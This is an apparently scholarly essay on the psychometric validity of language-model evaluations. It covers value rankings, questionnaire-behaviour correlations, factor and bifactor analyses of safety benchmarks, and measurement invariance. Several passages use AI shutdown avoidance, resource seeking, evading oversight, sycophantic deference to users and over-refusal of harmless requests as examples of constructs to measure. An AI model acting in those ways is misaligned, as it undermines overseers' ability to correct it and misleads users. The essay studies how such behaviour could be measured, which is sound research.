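Still, forcing a model to choose probably weakens the correlation. Suppose a model clearly prefers one value in 60 of the 120 pairs and has no preference in the other 60. If it has to answer, it chooses between those on some other basis, such as which value sounds more admirable. Half of the comparisons behind its stated ranking then have nothing to do with its priorities in a dilemma. If it can give a neutral answer instead, these comparisons drop out and the correlation rises, even though the model's values are the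 same.

Dropping neutral answers becomes a problem when few others are left. The models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the value questions. Mahajan and colleagues asked about each pair of values in both orders and five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions. A model that is neutral on 95% of them leaves 60 answers for ranking 16 values, and each value appears in only seven or eight of those on average. A ranking based on so few answers is too unreliable to correlate strongly with any other measure.

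The remaining answers also compare each value with a different set of other values. Suppose a model gives decisive answers about privacy in only two pairings, both against minor values, and chooses privacy both times. It gives decisive answers about truthfulness in 14 pairings and chooses truthfulness in 12. Privacy ranks higher, with a win rate of 100% to truthfulness's 86%, even though the model called the two equal when it compared them directly.

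The same problems affected the dilemmas in the third format. Llama models mostly kept picking a side, but Google's Gemma 3 4B called the two actions equal in about 70% of cases, and the 8B versions of Mistral 3 gave neutral answers in nearly all cases. The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence that models act against their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation an unreliable summary in this format and recommend modelling neutral answers instead of discarding them.

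### What a neutral answer means

When a model gives privacy and creativity equal weight, the tie is a definite position on both. The model may report the tie every time, so it isn't random error, and the tie concerns the same priorities as a decisive answer, so it isn't a second construct. Error arises only when a forced choice turns the tie into a win for one value, whether at random or through a bias such as picking the first option.

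"It depends" can also mean that the model has no general ranking for the value questions to measure. It might have settled priorities in each situation, such as putting privacy first in medical matters and protection first in emergencies. Or it might be unable to compare the two values at all. Economists have shown that such incomplete preferences can be coherent. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, Eliaz and Ok (2006) weakened the standard consistency condition on choices so that someone who can't rank every pair of options can still satisfy it.

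A small improvement to one option can help distinguish a tie from an incomplete preference. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever adds $100 to the salary, while someone who can't compare them will still hesitate. A researcher could likewise add a slight benefit to one action in a dilemma and see whether a model that was neutral between the actions now chooses it.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that forced choice records the same answer whether a respondent clearly prefers one option, is torn between weighty considerations, or finds the choice too trivial to matter.

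However, neutral options can also introduce method variance. Developers often train models to sound balanced on contested questions, so a model may answer "it depends" out of habit even when it reliably favours one side. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B mostly gave this answer to the value questions. A researcher could check for this habit by comparing each neutral answer with the model's forced choices on the same pair. The neutral answer probably reflects real indecision if those choices change with the order or wording, and is more likely to be hedging if they are consistent.

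### One conversation or two

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, changed two other features of the method: how specific the questionnaire was, and whether the model answered it in the same conversation as the behavioural task. They tested 11 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, on four tasks:

- **Risk-taking:** how many cards the model turned over in a game where each extra card could add to its gains or wipe them out.
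- **Sycophancy:** how often it gave up its first answer to a moral dilemma when the user suggested the opposite.
- **Honesty:** how it rated its confidence in answers to factual questions, and whether it gave the same rating when asked again.
- **Implicit bias:** whether it sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" under social groups in line with stereotypes.

The specific questionnaires were based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action mainly from a person's intention to do it. Intention depends on the person's attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control. The items named a policy for the task, such as following a loss-averse strategy in the card game over the next 20 rounds. Each task had two contrasting policies, which the model rated in separate runs. The general questionnaire was a 44-item Big Five inventory.

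Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature (the amount of randomness in its word choice) and random seed. With two policies, this produced about 54 pairs of questionnaire and behaviour scores per model. They calculated the correlation between the two scores within each model, then averaged the correlations across models.

| Task | Questionnaire scale | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
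|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 |

When the researchers separated the conversations, most of the correlation for honesty remained, but the correlation for sycophancy disappeared. The drop for risk-taking could be due to chance. The correlation for implicit bias remained but was negative in both conditions. The Big Five predicted almost nothing in either condition, with a correlation of at most .07 for the best trait on each task.

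Few of the models were close to the average correlation for honesty. In separate conversations, three models had correlations of .86 to .97, while seven were at .15 or below. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive average, and Qwen3 235B's average fell from .72 to −.14.

### Priming and common causes

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's self-reports and behaviour might correlate. Some lasting feature of the model may be a common cause of both, or the questionnaire may prime the behaviour because its text is still in the conversation when the model acts. Giving the questionnaire and the behavioural task in separate conversations removes priming.

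Answering a questionnaire first changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, and this priming had its largest effect on sycophancy. When the dilemmas came in a separate conversation from the questionnaire, models gave in to the user in 55% of them. Right after a questionnaire about using independent judgement, they almost never gave in, and after one about deferring when uncertain, they did so 43% of the time. Even the Big Five inventory, which doesn't mention deferring to users, reduced the rate to 17%. In the card game, it raised the average number of cards turned over from 8.9 to 13.2.

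Error from priming is hard to detect in a multitrait-multimethod matrix because, unlike ordinary method variance, it raises the correlation between different methods for the same construct, which looks like convergent validity. If a model answered a shutdown questionnaire just before an agentic shutdown task, and a resource questionnaire just before a resource task, priming could help the matrix pass all four criteria.

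A correlation that remains after separation may still come from the method. In the honesty task, the questionnaire and the behaviour both consist of numerical ratings, so a model's habits in using rating scales could affect both.

Text in the conversation also doesn't always bring a model's behaviour closer to what the text says. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking in the system prompt and told the model to follow that order in the dilemmas. Agreement between the ranking and the model's choices rose modestly in a few models and fell in many others, including the Claude models. A list of 16 abstract values may give a model less guidance than a questionnaire about the exact task it is about to do.

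The negative correlation for implicit bias probably results from the scoring, because Kocielnik and colleagues scored behaviour by how well it matched the policy in the questionnaire. A model might rate unbiased sorting 6 out of 7 and fast, intuitive sorting 3, but sort words by stereotype every time. Its behaviour would then score low against the policy it endorses and high against the other one. Over the 54 pairs, this would produce a strong negative correlation, even though the model's behaviour never changes.

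On this reading, the −.66 shows that models say they will sort without bias and then don't. Kocielnik and colleagues instead interpret it as showing that a stronger intention to be unbiased goes with more bias, by analogy with people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire. In a check within single conversations, they compared the change in intention between the two policies with the change in the raw bias score and found a slightly positive correlation of .16.

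As Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge, the difference between the two policies also accounts for most of the honesty and sycophancy correlations. Behaviour rose smoothly with the questionnaire score under a single policy only in the card game. For the other tasks, 54 pairs therefore provide little more information than two, and the published interval of .63 to .72 for honesty is much too narrow. When the researchers allowed for the clustering of scores within models, the honesty estimate was .47, with an interval of .06 to .89.

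### The unit of analysis

These studies calculated their correlations across different units. Mahajan and colleagues compared values within one model, and Kocielnik and colleagues compared runs of one model. Contreras compared different models, as did Jung and colleagues. Correlations across different units can differ in size and even in sign.

Suppose three AI models take a shutdown questionnaire and an agentic shutdown task under three system prompts, each making shutdown sound worse than the last. In the table, the first number is the questionnaire score and the second is the task score. Higher scores mean more shutdown avoidance.

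| | Mild prompt | Stronger prompt | Strongest prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 2, 6 |
| Model B | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Model C | 5, 1 | 6, 2 | 7, 3 | 6, 2 |

The two scores correlate at 1.00 within each model but at −1.00 across the three models' averages. Pooling all nine pairs gives a correlation of −.60, which describes neither relationship.

Which correlation to use depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether a prompt that changes a model's answers will also change its behaviour needs the correlation within models. A regulator who wants to pick the safest model by questionnaire needs the correlation across models. In this example, the regulator would pick Model A, which sounds the safest but behaves the worst.

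This reversal is a form of Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give the example of speed and accuracy. People who respond faster than others tend to be more accurate, but any one person becomes less accurate when hurrying.

Kocielnik and colleagues' data may show something similar. Models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks in the card game, with a standardised slope of .63 in the predicted direction, but the slope within models was −.05. The .63 is uncertain because it rests on 11 models. There was no relationship within models because nearly all of the variation in a model's self-report scores was random error, which could not have predicted behaviour in another conversation. When the researchers repeated the same combination of prompt, temperature and seed in another conversation, the neuroticism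 scores correlated with the first set at only .10, and the openness scores at .01.

A questionnaire that reliably distinguishes between models can therefore be useless for comparing runs of one model. Runs in which the models played 30 different characters are a fairer test of the Big Five. In those runs, openness scores correlated at .61 between conversations, but only at −.08 to .21 with behaviour in the same conversation.

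The unit also matters when researchers compare models with people. Excluding the implicit bias task, the average correlation for the specific questionnaires in the same conversation was .40, which Kocielnik and colleagues consider close to the human figure of about .47. But the human figure describes differences between people, while the .40 describes differences between runs of one model. On most tasks, their scores for separate conversations can't be used to compare models with each other either, because each model's behaviour counts once for a policy and once against it, and the two scores average out to about the same for every model.

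A high correlation across values between a model's stated ranking and its choices may also reveal nothing about how that model differs from others. If all models put truthfulness near the top and creativity near the bottom, both in what they say and in what they do, every model will have a high correlation. To test for this, a researcher could correlate each model's stated ranking with the other models' choices. If these correlations are as high as the correlation with the model's own choices, the agreement comes from priorities that all the models share.

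### A factor across models and a goal within one

Factor analysis has the same limitation, because a factor found across models describes how the models differ from each other. Suppose scores for shutdown avoidance, resource seeking and evading oversight correlate at .50 across models. A single factor reproduces these correlations, and a researcher might call it a drive for power. But the correlations could arise because some developers train harder than others against all three behaviours. Within each model, the three could be separate habits with different triggers, so a prompt that increases one leaves the others unchanged.

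Kievit and colleagues describe simulations in which every simulated person varied over time along two, three or four dimensions, yet a one-factor model adequately fitted the differences between people. Moeller (2022), in *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science*, warns that a structure found between people may fail to describe any of them. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* discusses real data from a study by Fisher and colleagues, in which people who were more fearful also avoided more. Within individuals, the correlation between fear and avoidance varied widely, and for a few people it was negative.

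*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that a standard factor analysis also assumes the same loadings for every AI model. If a question about shutdown measures a survival motive in one model and a trained script in another, the estimated loading combines the two. The paper suggests mixture models, which allow groups of AI models to have different factor structures.

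Finding no factor across models also doesn't show whether any one model has a unitary goal. If every model had the same strong goal of avoiding shutdown, the models would not differ on it, and no factor for it would appear. To test whether one model has a unitary goal, a researcher has to vary something that should affect the goal, such as the threat of shutdown, and see whether all the measures change together across many contexts.

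Some evidence suggests that a single ranking doesn't fully describe one model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examined how OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose in the Moral Machine dilemmas, which ask whom a self-driving car should spare. If a model had one ranking and added only random noise to each choice, then a model that picked A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The choices of gpt-oss-20b violated this rule by more than sampling noise could explain, and several rankings predicted them better than one.

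This is compatible with the high accuracy of the single rankings in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, because one ranking can predict most choices correctly and still miss systematic exceptions. It also does not show that the model has several goals. If each ranking applies in recognisable situations, the model may have stable priorities that depend on the context, and "it depends" would be an accurate answer to a general question about its priorities.

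## A general factor or several: eight safety benchmarks

Factors found across models can show whether models differ from each other in one general way or in several, but not whether any one model has a unitary goal. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for such factors in the scores of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The benchmarks measure behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests and avoiding common falsehoods, rather than goals. But a study that combined many measures of shutdown avoidance would also have to choose between one factor and several.

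### Three factors from 28 correlations

The researchers first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They used an item response model, in which the probability that a model passes an item is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates models of higher and lower ability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time. "Ability" means only doing well by the benchmark's own standard, so on most of these benchmarks a model shows high ability by refusing.

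They then ran an exploratory factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 models that had a valid score for every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The single factor fitted badly, with a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) of .32, when values below .06 conventionally count as close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI), for which the usual threshold is .95, was .88 with two factors and .97 with three.

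Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three factors, but the evidence for the third is weaker than for the second. The RMSEA never reached close fit. Parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those found in random data, kept three in one version and two in another. In a separate analysis of the individual items, a second dimension improved the log-likelihood of held-out models' answers by 14,718 and a third by 6,794, while a criterion that penalises extra parameters was best at two dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that they can't determine whether there are two factors or three. Eight benchmarks have only 28 correlations between them, and a three-factor solution leaves seven degrees of freedom.

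The three factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness correlated at .65 with contextual harm and at .01 with truthfulness, which counts against a general safety factor behind all eight benchmarks. If such a factor produced both correlations, its loadings on refusal strictness and contextual harm would have to multiply to .65. Neither loading can exceed 1, so its loading on refusal strictness would be at least .65. To produce the .01 correlation, its loading on truthfulness could then be at most about .015, so it would be a factor of refusing with almost no connection to truthfulness.

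Refusing more requests is not always safer, either. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, while HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard correlated at between −.67 and −.77 with scores on the other two. A model that refused everything would do very well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but very badly on OR-Bench-Hard.

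### Three ways of scoring

Each benchmark came with its own scorer, and the researchers kept the one its creators had prescribed. The factors follow the scorers closely.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scorer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model as judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
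| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model as judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model as judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
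| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |

The study describes five of the benchmarks as tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. If the factors reflected only what the benchmarks test, these five should load on the same factor. Instead, the three scored by language-model judges load on the refusal-strictness factor, AdvBench loads with the other benchmark scored by string matching, and Do-Not-Answer loads with TruthfulQA.

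A scorer could itself produce a factor. String matching typically looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so it misses refusals worded differently. Models differ in how they phrase refusals, and this difference would affect every benchmark that relies on such phrases. A language-model judge reads the whole reply but might count an answer full of warnings as a refusal. For a model that gives many warnings, this would raise the HarmBench score and lower the OR-Bench-Hard score, so even the negative correlations could come partly from the judge.

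Factor analysis can't distinguish the two explanations, because it uses only the correlations. A model with three constructs and a model with three scoring methods would have the same loadings, so they would fit equally well. Separating them requires measuring each construct with each method, as in Campbell and Fiske's matrix. Desai and colleagues' comparison of scoring formats had the same weakness.

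But scoring can't explain everything. Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at .65 even though their benchmarks use different scorers, so the two kinds of scorer agree to a considerable extent about which models refuse. The scoring explanation is weakest for the truthfulness factor. Scores on Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA correlated at .52, although Do-Not-Answer's classifier and TruthfulQA's similarity model have little in common except that neither is a string matcher or a language-model judge.

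The correlation of −.56 between scores on TruthfulQA and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark doesn't fit the grouping. If each benchmark loaded only on its own factor, and those factors correlated at .01, the two sets of scores would be almost unrelated. At least one benchmark must therefore also depend on another factor, which the names and the table leave out.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that judges are imperfect and that their factor names summarise patterns of loadings and may not be validated constructs, but they don't discuss the overlap between factors and scorers. They also found that scorers differ in random error. When they collected replies from the same models again, the score changed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. Their item-level analysis reached similar conclusions to the main one, but it used the same scores, so it would reproduce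 any effect of the scorers.

Rescoring the existing replies would test the scoring explanation without running the models again. The smallest useful version would have HarmBench's judge score the AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer replies, about 177,000 across the 134 models. If both benchmarks then loaded on the refusal factor, it would mean that their original scorers had separated them from it. If they stayed apart from HarmBench, the cause would more likely be their prompts or a real difference between kinds of refusal.

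Using one judge for all eight benchmarks would remove the differences between scorers, but every score would then share that judge's errors, which could create a general factor. A better design would apply a string matcher, a classifier and a language-model judge to every reply on the six benchmarks about refusing or answering requests. This would give 18 scores, one for each pairing of benchmark and scorer. Scores of the same reply also share that reply's random variation, so the researchers would need a second set of replies to see how much of the agreement between scorers repeats.

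### How large is the general factor?

A *bifactor model* estimates how much the scores have in common, which choosing a number of factors doesn't show. It gives every score a loading on a general factor and another on a specific factor for its group. The model has the same form as the score equation, with the general factor in place of the construct and the specific factor in place of the method. All the factors are uncorrelated. If all the scores concern the same goal and are grouped by method, the general factor represents what the methods have in common, and each specific factor represents what only one method measures.

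Researchers often summarise such a model with two indices. *Omega hierarchical* is the share of variance in the total score that comes from the general factor:

omega hierarchical = (sum of general loadings)² / variance of the total score

*Explained common variance* leaves out the error and compares the factors score by score:

explained common variance = sum of squared general loadings / sum of all squared loadings

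Suppose a researcher measures shutdown avoidance with three questionnaires, three agentic tasks and three probes of activations. Each of the nine scores has a variance of 1 and loads .5 on the general factor and .6 on a specific factor. The general factor explains .25 of each score's variance, the specific factor explains .36, and the remaining .39 is error.

The general factor contributes (9 × .5)² = 20.25 to the variance of the sum of all nine scores. Each of the three specific factors contributes (3 × .6)² = 3.24, for a total of 9.72, and error contributes 9 × .39 = 3.51. The total variance is 33.48, so omega hierarchical is 20.25/33.48, or about .60. Explained common variance is (9 × .25)/(9 × .25 + 9 × .36), or about .41.

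The total score mostly reflects one goal (omega hierarchical = .60), even though most of the repeatable variance in the individual scores is specific to a method (explained common variance = .41). This is possible because adding scores strengthens what they all share, while the effects of different methods partly cancel. Omega hierarchical therefore depends on how many methods and measures the total includes, but explained common variance doesn't, as long as the loadings stay the same.

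| Design | Omega hierarchical | Explained common variance |
|---|---|---|
| Three methods, three measures each | .60 | .41 |
| Three methods, ten measures each | .65 | .41 |
| Six methods, three measures each | .75 | .41 |

With three methods, omega hierarchical can't rise above .68 however many measures the researcher adds to each, because the method effects remain. Only more methods would bring it closer to 1. A high value for the total score also doesn't mean that part of the total measures the general factor well. In the original design, the general factor accounts for only 34% of the variance in the sum of the three questionnaires, and a score from the questionnaires alone would depend more on the questionnaire factor than on the goal.

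Neither index shows what the factors are. The general factor could be the goal or something else that affects all three methods, such as how readily a model recognises a test. The indices also don't show that a general factor exists, because the researcher must adopt the bifactor reading before calculating them. In this example, scores correlate at .61 within a method and .25 across methods. Three correlated factors with no general factor produce exactly the same correlations if each score loads about .78 on its own factor and the factors correlate at .41. On that reading, models have a stated goal, an enacted goal and an internally represented goal that are moderately related.

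### General factors on two leaderboards

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, to compare a bifactor model with five other structures. They analysed the results of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks of abilities such as mathematics, expert knowledge and following instructions. The benchmarks contain over 20,000 items, too many to model at once, so the researchers drew 400 random samples of items and fitted all six structures to each sample.

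The table gives median results from one of their comparisons. Held-out accuracy is how well a structure predicted answers it had not been fitted to, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Structure | CFI | Held-out accuracy | Average held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated factors, one per benchmark | .31 | .90 | .25 |
| One general factor | .70 | .87 | .28 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | .76 | .89 | .25 |
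| Correlated benchmark factors | .76 | .55 | .25 |
| Bifactor | .80 | .91 | .24 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | .86 | .58 | .24 |

Hardy and colleagues preferred the ordinary bifactor model, which fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in all the samples. With thousands of AI models, though, even a small improvement is significant. The bifactor model's CFI of .80 is well short of .95, and every structure they tried underestimated how strongly the benchmarks are related.

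The general factor had a reliability of .85. After the model accounted for this factor, little reliable variance remained in most benchmarks. The specific factors for instruction following and mathematics had reliabilities of .68 and .62, but the other four ranged from .25 to .29. A separate score for one of those four benchmarks therefore adds little reliable information beyond the general factor.

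The general factor was also strongly related to the number of parameters in a model. This supports reading it as general capability, which tends to grow with size. In a study of goals, the same relationship could mean that the general factor measures comprehension rather than a goal, because larger models might score higher on every test of shutdown avoidance by understanding the scenarios better.

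In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined newer models on a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The main analysis used scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning or effort setting. Four of the benchmarks were economic, meaning that they imitate professional work or require a model to use tools over several steps. Zhu asked whether these four measured anything that the other eight did not.

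Parallel analysis kept one factor. The largest eigenvalue, which reflects how much variance a factor explains, was 9.53, against a threshold of 1.79 from random data. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The economic benchmarks therefore did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance the three explained. This share is calculated like explained common variance, but the two are not comparable, because the first factor in an unrotated extraction accounts for as much shared variance as possible, including variance that a bifactor model would assign to specific factors. In the example with nine measures of shutdown avoidance, the first factor would account for 61%, while explained common variance is 41%. Even if the three factors were unrelated and equally large, the first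 would account for 33%.

Newer models tend to score higher on everything, and release date explained about half the variance in the dominant factor's scores. After Zhu removed the linear effect of date from every benchmark, the dominant factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so its size is very uncertain.

After the adjustment for date, the four economic benchmarks loaded on one factor in the three-factor solution, which Zhu treats as exploratory. But Terminal-Bench Hard, a coding benchmark outside the economic group, loaded .82 on the same factor, higher than two of the four economic benchmarks. Like the economic benchmarks, it requires an AI model to carry out a task over many steps. The factor may therefore reflect this agentic format as much as economic content, the same ambiguity as in the safety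 benchmarks.

The result of a prediction test differed from that of parallel analysis. Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks, using either their average or three factors. With the best-performing method, a form of linear regression, the average explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%, so the benchmarks seem to contain some structure that a single index misses. The gain was about as large for the non-economic benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the economic ones are distinct. With methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the three factors, although these methods were less accurate overall.

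### Objections to bifactor models

A good fit is weak evidence for a bifactor model, because such models often fit data that have a different structure, as the earlier simulation with correlated factors showed. One reason is that they have more parameters. For nine scores in three groups, a model with three correlated factors estimates nine loadings and three correlations, while a bifactor model estimates 18 loadings. The six extra parameters can fit small irregularities unrelated to a general factor.

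Hardy and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the benchmark labels, so that each specific factor covered a random mixture of items. They report that the more flexible structures could still fit well. Good fit therefore did not depend on grouping the items correctly, and a specific factor named after a benchmark may reflect little that is specific to that benchmark.

They agree that the bifactor model they chose is prone to overfitting, but argue that it had the best overall record once they also considered held-out prediction. However, held-out prediction hardly distinguishes it from one alternative, a model with unrelated benchmark factors and no general factor. The bifactor model's held-out accuracy was .91, and the alternative's was .90. The unrelated-factors model is ruled out because it can't explain why the benchmarks correlate.

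The bifactor model's large advantage over correlated factors (.91 against .55) is hard to trust. The correlated-factors model includes unrelated factors as a special case, and with six benchmarks it adds only 15 correlations. Overfitting 15 parameters to thousands of models should not reduce accuracy from .90 almost to chance, especially when the average error stayed at .25. A problem in estimating or scoring the correlated factors seems more likely, so this comparison is weak evidence about which structure is right.

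Hardy and colleagues also defend the bifactor model as a practical compromise between fit, prediction, simplicity and ease of interpretation. They expect that larger samples of items would favour the version with correlated specific factors, but say this would not make that version more likely to be the true structure. This defence is reasonable for a model that summarises a leaderboard, but it gives less support to the claim that AI models have a general goal, which requires the general factor to be more than a convenient summary.

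Another objection is that a general factor can come from differences between groups. In *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, Strauss and Preacher simulated 7,500 people grouped into 250 clusters, like pupils in schools. One factor distinguished the clusters, and four correlated factors distinguished people within them. A bifactor model fitted without accounting for the clusters usually overstated the general loadings and understated the specific ones. In one condition, where 30% of the variance lay between clusters and the four factors correlated at .70, the average standardised loadings were .71 on the general factor and .37 on the specific ones.

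Strauss and Preacher found the same pattern in the mathematics and science scores of 8,074 American pupils in 211 schools. A bifactor model that did not account for schools had an omega hierarchical of .93 and an explained common variance of .88, which would normally count as strong support for a general factor. But they preferred a model with one factor for differences between schools and separate mathematics and science factors for pupils within schools.

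The objection weakens the case for this general factor less than those figures suggest. Mathematics and science still correlated at .81 within schools, so pupils at the same school also differ in something general. The simulation, too, always included correlated factors within clusters, and Strauss and Preacher attribute much of the distortion to forcing those factors to be uncorrelated.

But clustering by developer can create a general factor by itself. Suppose that differences in how much safety training developers do account for 30% of the variance in every benchmark score, and that the benchmarks are uncorrelated among models from the same developer. Across all models, any two benchmarks then correlate at .30, and a single general factor with loadings of about .55 fits perfectly. This factor captures differences between developers but does not measure how one developer's models differ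 from each other.

This is a practical concern because language models come in families. Four developers (Alibaba, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Google) supplied 88 of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, and the factor analysis treated every model as independent. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models. In their later analyses, Hardy and colleagues adjusted for who had contributed each entry, and the general factor's relationship with model size remained stable. But those analyses assumed a bifactor structure, so they can't show whether that structure would have emerged without the families.

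Zhu's results partly answer the simplest version of the objection. Keeping one configuration per base model raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 90.2%, so repeated settings of the same model did not create the dominant factor. But removing only seven of the 96 configurations changed the share by 16 points, so the estimate is not precise. The remaining data also still included different models from the same developer.

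A defender can also reply that a general factor reflecting differences between model families is still real, and useful to a regulator comparing developers. But it would be a mistake to read such a factor as a disposition that varies among models of the same family. A researcher could test for variation within families by subtracting each family's average from its models' scores and repeating the factor analysis. If the general factor disappears, it reflected only differences between families.

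## Whether a measure means the same in every context

Subtracting each family's average removes differences in level between developers, but it assumes that a score depends on the factor in the same way in every family. Comparing scores across languages, or between scenarios that look like tests and scenarios that look like real use, requires the same assumption, which psychologists call *measurement invariance*.

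Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defined it as a condition on the distribution of scores:

F(*x* | *w*, *v*) = F(*x* | *w*)

Here *x* is the set of scores, *w* is the level of the construct, and *v* is the group. Among individuals with the same level of the construct, any given score must be equally likely in every group. For shutdown avoidance, the groups could be contexts. Two AI models with equally strong goals would then have the same chance of scoring 60, even if one faced a test-like scenario and the other a deployment-like one. Average scores could differ between the contexts only if the goal itself were stronger in one of them.

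### Four steps

Because the construct is unobserved, researchers check the condition indirectly. They fit the score equation in each group, combining everything the construct doesn't explain into one residual. They then require the parts of the equation to be equal across groups, adding one part at each step.

| Step | What must be equal across groups | What it allows researchers to compare |
|---|---|---|
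| Configural | Which measures load on which factors | The general structure only |
| Metric, or weak | Loadings as well | How much the construct varies and what it correlates with |
| Scalar, or strong | Intercepts as well | Average levels of the construct |
| Residual, or strict | Residual variances as well | Individual scores, such as those above a cut-off |

Meredith argued that if a measure passes all four steps, individuals with the same level of the construct almost certainly have the same average and spread of scores in every group. This does not quite prove invariance, which requires the whole distribution of their scores to be the same.

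At each step, the researcher makes another set of parameters equal and tests whether the model fits significantly worse. Meredith's example used 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. A model with equal loadings, but with some intercepts and residual variances free to differ between the women and the men, had a chi-square of about 135 on 127 degrees of freedom. Making the residual variances equal raised it by 8.04 on 2 degrees of freedom (p = .018). Making the intercepts equal as well raised it by another 47.78 on 8 degrees of freedom, above the 15.5 needed for significance. Meredith attributed the difference in one intercept, for a test of general knowledge, to the men's better education.

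The chi-square test depends heavily on sample size. If the residual variances really differed as much as they seemed to, chi-square would rise by only about 3 on average in the same test on 25 AI models, short of the 5.99 needed for significance, but by about 156 on 4,000 models. A small study can therefore pass every step because it has too little data to detect a difference, and a large one can fail because of a trivial difference.

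Many researchers therefore also use cut-offs that depend less on sample size. They count a step as failed if the CFI falls by more than .01 or the RMSEA rises by more than .015. These indices describe the whole model, so one badly shifted intercept among 50 stable ones may hardly change them.

The standard analysis also treats the groups as separate samples. A study that tests the same AI models in two contexts has to analyse the contexts together and let each measure's residuals correlate across them, because a model that reacts unusually to a measure in one context may do so again in the other.

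### Personality tests in people and language models

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, asked whether a Big Five questionnaire has the same structure in language models as in people. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item questionnaire 100 times in each of several settings. Repeating the same prompt produced almost no variation, so in most settings the model played 100 briefly described characters, such as a vegan who practises yoga daily. In another setting, the researchers fixed the answer to the first item and let the model answer the rest.

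In people, the items fall into five groups, one per trait, and forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items load in opposite directions. No language model showed these five groups in any setting, although GPT-4 partly separated the two kinds of item. When Sühr and colleagues fitted a five-factor model to the answers given in character, the CFI was .53 to .58 for GPT-4 and at most .36 for the others. Because no language model's answers fitted the basic structure, invariance failed at the configural step, and the researchers did not go on to test whether loadings and intercepts were equal.

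They conclude that either current language models don't necessarily have personality in the human sense, or the questionnaire measures something different in them. They argue that in both cases it is futile to give models a personality test designed for people.

The fit indices are weaker evidence for this than the missing groups of items. The five-factor model also fitted people badly, with a CFI of .71 on a similar questionnaire. When the researchers modelled each trait separately, GPT-4 (.74 to .78) came close to people (.79). Even a correct model with 60 items can fit badly when it is tested on 100 questionnaires. The contrast was clearer when the researchers split each trait into three narrower ones, which raised the CFI to .90 for people and lowered it to about .5 for GPT-4.

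The researchers also found a difference that would count as a failure at the scalar step. On another questionnaire, their index of agreement, which is twice the answer bias in Meyer and colleagues' equation, was close to zero for the average person, but 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. Such a bias raises the intercept of every item regardless of personality.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, later compared how strongly one item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, loaded on open-mindedness in people and in GPT-4. The loading was .60 in 470 people and .25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variance in people's answers to the item and about 6% in GPT-4's. They again suggest that the item may be a poor measure of open-mindedness in language models, or that the models' answers may not follow the human traits at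 all.

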